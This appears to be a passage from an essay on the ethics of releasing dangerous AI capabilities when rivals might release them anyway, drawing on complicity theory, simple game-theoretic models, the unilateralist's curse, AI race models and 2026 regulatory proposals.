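Glover imagined 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The following week, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed no one, yet the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, which is one lunch. By the same reasoning, if 100 releases together cause serious harm, they can't all be harmless, even if each adds too little to measure.

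In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined two people who shoot the same victim at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter alone changes whether the victim dies, but together they kill him. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. This reasoning applies fairly well to two developers that both publish a dangerous model. It applies less clearly when one developer publishes and the other only would have, because the second has not done anything.

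Shevlane and Dafoe proposed that researchers ignore the likelihood that someone else will publish and instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Glover had doubts about tests of this kind. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he pointed out that the answer depends on how one describes the act. Publishing dangerous work sounds like a terrible rule for a whole field, but if the rule covers only work that someone else would certainly have published anyway, it may add no harm even if everyone follows it. A rule that ignores what others will do can also make things worse, as when one country disarms and its enemies do not.

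Glover's objection works if researchers know the facts, but they usually have only a forecast, often a self-serving one, and many may be making the same excuse at once. A rule against relying on such forecasts could therefore lead to better decisions, even though it will occasionally stop someone from publishing harmless work.

Theories of complicity deal with how far people are responsible for wrongs they help others commit. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argued that people who intentionally take part in what a group does are accountable for it, even if their own part changed nothing. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew made a noticeable difference. A developer that publishes a model for programmers has not intentionally joined a burglar's plan, so Kutz's principle applies less clearly to it than to someone who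 built the model to order for a criminal gang.

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treated complicity as a matter of degree. The degree depends on how bad the wrong is, what the helper knew, how much the help contributed, and how far the helper shared the wrongdoer's aims. They accepted that some complicity is justified, for instance when it is the only way to help people in danger.

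Two papers have applied ideas about shared responsibility to AI. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) argues that developers bear some responsibility for uses they could reasonably have foreseen, even if they did not want them, though taking steps to make those uses less likely might absolve them. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) considers a stricter theory by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, which by default holds everyone whose actions contributed to an outcome fully responsible, whatever they intended. That could include the developers of hacking tools, but the paper questions whether they can foresee or prevent the consequences well enough to deserve blame.

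Complicity thus gives a developer a reason not to release a capability even after a rival has released it. This reason is rarely decisive by itself, because withholding the capability would not protect any victims. Complicity matters more for what a developer owes people afterwards. A company that helped to cause a harm should help to repair it, for example by paying for detection tools or responding quickly to victims. It can't refuse because the victims would have suffered anyway.

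### When the argument succeeds

The replaceability argument can justify a release if these conditions hold:

- The comparable system is already public, or people with nothing to gain have good evidence that it soon will be. Any delay would be too short for defenders to use.
- The same attackers can obtain the rival's system and do as much with it.
- The new release will not attract many more attackers or help the existing ones do more.
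- The benefits would not come from the rival's system anyway, and the developer could not provide them through restricted access.
- The developer is not making a tool mainly for wrongdoers, or breaking a promise that others relied on.

The first three support the claim that the release adds little harm. The fourth is needed because even a small harm needs some benefit to outweigh it. The last allows for objections that do not depend on the outcome.

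The argument that someone else will release a capability anyway was fairly strong when OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, because comparable models were already public and OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. The argument would have been much weaker in February 2019, when OpenAI only expected others to catch up.

An outsider can test a developer's sincerity by asking whether it would have released its model if the rival had not released one. Christensen distinguishes between arms exporters who sell only when they expect the sale to make no difference and those who would sell anyway. A developer that always planned to release its model may still be right that the release adds little harm, but the rival's model was not its reason for releasing.

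## What happens when every developer reasons this way

The replaceability argument treats other developers' plans as fixed, but those developers are making forecasts too, including about what this developer will do.

### Two developers who each expect the other to release

Suppose two developers, A and B, have built the same dangerous capability, and each must decide whether to release it without knowing what the other will do. The invented scores below combine a developer's revenue with its concern about the harm. In each pair, A's score comes first.

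| | B withholds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A withholds | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A releases | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B withholds, A does better by withholding too (3 rather than 2). If B releases, A does better by releasing (1 rather than 0). The same holds for B. So there are two stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, in which neither developer can gain by changing its choice alone. Either both withhold or both release, and both developers prefer the outcome in which both withhold.

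The outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do. If A thinks B will release with probability *p*, withholding is worth 3(1 − *p*) on average and releasing is worth 2(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 2 − *p*. Withholding is better only if *p* is below one half. If each developer thinks the other is 60 percent likely to release, both will release, and each will take the other's release as confirmation of its estimate.

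Something like both outcomes occurred with GPT-2. Hugging Face and AI21 Labs held back while OpenAI did, but Grover's developers released their largest model because others had already released theirs.

The problem is harder if being first is very profitable. If a lone release scored 4 instead of 2, each developer would do better by releasing, no matter what the other did. Reassuring the developers about each other would then not help, because only the bad outcome would be stable.

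### The unilateralist's curse

A group can make a bad decision even if nobody in it cares about money or winning. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes people who all want what is best for everyone, but who each judge an action's value separately, and sometimes wrongly. If any of them can act alone, whether the action is taken depends on the judgment of the most optimistic person.

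If each of *N* developers has an independent probability *p* of wrongly judging a release safe, the chance that at least one of them releases is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If five developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of error, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent. With ten developers it is 65 percent. Real developers profit from releases, so they probably err towards optimism. If each of the five had a 20 percent chance of error, the result would be 67 percent. But developers read the same research and run similar tests, so they will often be wrong together, which lowers the figure. If each had a 10 percent chance of error and all five always made the same mistake, it would be 10 percent.

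A rival's release is therefore weak evidence that releasing is safe, because the rival may be the developer that most underestimated the danger. A developer that notices one release should also ask how many others have a comparable model and are withholding it.

One of the paper's historical examples resembles the replaceability argument. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that a chain reaction in uranium could cause an enormous explosion, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he concluded that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after coming to believe he had overestimated the German threat.

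### Remedies for the curse, and objections

The simplest remedy is for developers to share their evidence before anyone acts. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledged that people often still disagree after sharing evidence, and that sharing the details may spread the dangerous information.

A developer can also correct for the curse privately by asking what the release would be worth if everyone else who could make it had decided against it. In one of the paper's worked examples, a person deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero. The estimate should exceed 0.54 when two people can act, and 1, the size of the typical error, when four can.

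Lastly, developers can keep their own opinions but let the group decide, by following existing laws or holding a vote. If the five developers in the example voted and all obeyed the majority, a wrong release would need at least three mistaken votes, and its chance would fall from 41 percent when each acts alone to under 1 percent. Scientists did something similar in 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar settled on guidelines the following February.

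The main objection is that much progress has come from people who defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues conceded that their principle might not have improved history on the whole, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its case on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues answered the objection by suggesting that people may remember the successful mavericks better than the harmful ones, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that some rashness helped. AI companies compete to be first, so they are unlikely to be too deferential.

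*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse is not an inherent flaw in collective action, because rational people allow for it. That is right in principle, but to allow for the curse a developer needs to know roughly how many others could make the same release, which is hard to estimate because companies keep their strongest models secret.

Voting has its own difficulties. If only those able to release a capability may vote, a company that thought it too dangerous to build gets no say. And one developer that undervalues an agreement to withhold can make it fail, since it works only if everyone keeps to it.

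### How small steps add up

Developers can all be right about their own releases and still produce a combined risk that is too high, because a moving baseline allows "risk creep". Suppose every release adds 5 percent to the risk existing at the time, and every developer considers 5 percent acceptable. After fifteen releases, the risk is 1.05^15, or 2.08, times its starting level.

A fixed baseline prevents this if everyone uses it. If developers agree never to let the risk rise more than 25 percent above its starting level, they can make four releases, which together raise it by 22 percent, but a fifth release would exceed the limit.

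If only one developer keeps to this limit, other companies' releases still count toward it and leave that developer with fewer of its own. If its rivals have already made four, it cannot make even its first. Its restraint also prevents only part of the increase in risk. Suppose five developers would have made three releases each, raising the risk by 108 percent in total. If one of them withholds all three of its own and the rest carry on, the other twelve still raise the risk by 80 percent. That developer has given up all of its releases to prevent about a quarter of the increase.

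The pace of releases matters as well as their number. If defenders remove 2 percent of the remaining risk each month, fifteen monthly releases raise the risk by about 54 percent, but with one release every three months, the risk slowly falls.

### The case against holding back alone

The main argument against restraint is that if responsible companies fall behind, careless ones win the customers and set the standards that everyone else follows. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the fullest case for staying in front. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" in which a successful company shows that good practices are possible and rivals copy them. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and says those companies then usually take more interest in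 the practice.

Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. If those practices are still inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, getting others to copy them does not make up for encouraging the race.

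The argument is also a more convincing reason to keep building models than to release every capability. With Fable 5, Anthropic could compete for most customers while keeping its restriction on hacking. Restraint can also set standards, as it did in 2019, when others imitated OpenAI.

### What models of AI races predict

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how many precautions to take, from none to complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, but a disaster is more likely if the winner has taken fewer of them. The danger also depends on enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at half enmity, it considers it half as bad.

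The table applies the paper's formulas to a case where the largest possible skill advantage is worth as much as dropping all precautions.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Full enmity, nobody knows any team's skill | 50% | 80% |
| Full enmity, everyone knows every team's skill | 67% | 83% |
| Half enmity, nobody knows any team's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Half enmity, everyone knows every team's skill | 42% | 67% |

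In the paper, more teams and more hostility between them increase the risk. So does knowing more about rivals' progress, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. A leader with a long enough lead takes every precaution, which gives some support to those who want a careful company in front. The paper also describes a ratchet, in which each team trims its precautions slightly in response to the others until all are taking large risks. A safety policy that only requires a company to stay a little safer than its rivals would not stop this.

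Fudenberg and Koh (2026) were more hopeful about cooperation in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two profit-seeking firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, both race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can do better by pacing themselves to safety research. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is stable, as in the two-developer game.

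The risk needed to make firms slow down could be uncomfortably high. Suppose that both firms' profits would grow by 10 percent a year if both developed at full speed, that safety research can keep up with half that speed, and that the risk of disaster is constant whenever development outpaces safety research. By the paper's formulas, pacing together is then more profitable than racing only if racing carries a risk of disaster above about 5 percent a year. At 4 percent, racing would be more profitable, even though no government would license a power station with that level of risk. The firms in this model care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if society's losses were counted too.

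The two models seem to give opposite results on openness. Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, since a firm can build a lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions only once, so learning that a rival is close only pushes them to take fewer. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep watching each other and respond if one breaks an agreement, which is closer to the position of companies that release several AI models a year.

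In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), firms that build on a shared AI provider invest more when they compete on safety than when they coordinate, although competition also leaves them less profit to invest. The increase is most plausible for kinds of safety that customers notice. Someone choosing a programming assistant may care whether it deletes files, but has less reason to care whether it helps burglars rob a stranger.

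The same difference limits what Fudenberg and Koh's result implies for withheld capabilities. In their model, firms slow down because a disaster would ruin them, and firms that have little to lose keep racing. A company that releases a hacking tool may suffer very little while its victims suffer a lot, so it may have little reason to slow down.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also offers some evidence from people playing such games. Players based their choices partly on what their opponent had done before, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. A laboratory game is very different from a company's decision-making, but the result suggests watching the companies in second and third place at least as closely as the leader.

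### Changing what developers expect

Outside testing can correct a developer's mistaken belief that its rivals have caught up. AISI and CAISI already test models they can obtain, but they learn about secret models only if companies cooperate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that every frontier company give independent evaluators roughly the access its own employees have. Anthropic has since begun doing so. If rivals did the same, a company could have some confidence that they were keeping their promises, even though it couldn't see their secrets.

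Companies could also agree not to cross certain capability thresholds without specified safeguards. In the two-developer game, believable promises from both developers would be enough to move them from the bad outcome to the good one. But Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law limits what rivals may agree to.

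Someone also has to measure whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework for relying on evaluation methods and certified assessors that did not yet exist. Each company could interpret a vague threshold in its own favour and suspect its rivals of doing the same.

Law can discourage release even when promises can't. In the version of the game where releasing alone scores 4, a two-point penalty for releasing would reduce that score to 2, and the score for releasing alongside the rival from 1 to −1. Withholding would then be better whatever the rival did. Liability for harm also favors withholding, because it makes the developer bear some of the losses that would otherwise fall on strangers.

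### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November 2026, called for law. Voluntary commitments were not enough, he argued, because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, set out the five things he wants legislation to include:

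- a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents;
- mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with government power to block releases and even internal training;
- embedded evaluators at every frontier company;
- a speed limit on AI that improves AI, such as a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build its successors;
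- control over how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The second and fifth are the most relevant to withheld capabilities. Amodei had considered limiting the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) reports that he now prefers to block models that reach a capability threshold without matching safety and security, because this rewards companies for making models safer. Under such a rule, a developer could no longer use a rival's release as an excuse for its own, because the rival would need the same safeguards and the government could act against it if it had released without them.

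OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for capability thresholds that day, but Parekh points out that they did not say who would enforce them. In September the leading companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported in early December that no new laws had followed.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but small companies can't. A fixed cost does take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1 percent of revenue from a company earning $20 billion and 20 percent from one earning $100 million. Karpf (2026),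 in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

The strength of the charge depends on where lawmakers set the threshold. Amodei's rules are for frontier models, while Sacks was worried about the many small custom models that businesses use. A high threshold would exempt nearly all of those. Open-weight developers near the frontier have a stronger complaint. If the law demands safeguards that users cannot remove, their models may be unable to comply even where a closed service could, so the rule would eliminate some of Anthropic's competitors.

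That would benefit Anthropic, but it doesn't prove the rule wrong, since removable safeguards also make such releases dangerous. The proposals would bind Anthropic too. They would let the government stop its training runs, and Amodei opposes letting compliance shield companies from lawsuits. An unpublished order shut down two of the company's models in June, so it also has reason to want what he calls a "well-defined administrative process". Lawmakers could reduce the advantage to large companies by paying for the testing themselves and letting an agency with no stake in the result set the thresholds.

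### Whether the rules could reach publishers abroad

American law could not directly stop a company in Beijing from publishing a model's weights. It could forbid American companies to host or use the model, but criminals would ignore that and download it from somewhere else. The EU's ban on nudifying tools has the same weakness. Bostrom and colleagues foresaw the general problem. Even if everyone obeys national law, the unilateralist's curse still applies between countries, so the country with the most favourable view of a release decides for the world.

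Amodei wants to slow foreign developers by other means. He would block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in foreign data centres, protect model weights from theft, and crack down on distillation. These measures could lengthen the replication lag, but they don't give a foreign developer any reason to withhold what it builds.

National rules would still help. Suppose two of the five developers in the earlier example are abroad and a law reliably prevents the other three from releasing by mistake. The chance that any developer does so then falls from 41 to 19 percent. The domestic companies also have one less reason to hurry, because they no longer have to fear each other.

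Only the foreign developers' own governments could bind them in the same way. Amodei intends his principles for other countries' laws as well, and he wants the United States to seek an agreement with China on AI safety. China may have its own reasons to agree, since attackers can also use a freely available hacking model against Chinese networks. Its proposed export controls on hacking tools and Moonshot's decision to trim K3.1 Pro suggest some interest in restraint. So far the two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which they could use to warn each other about a dangerous release but not to prevent one.
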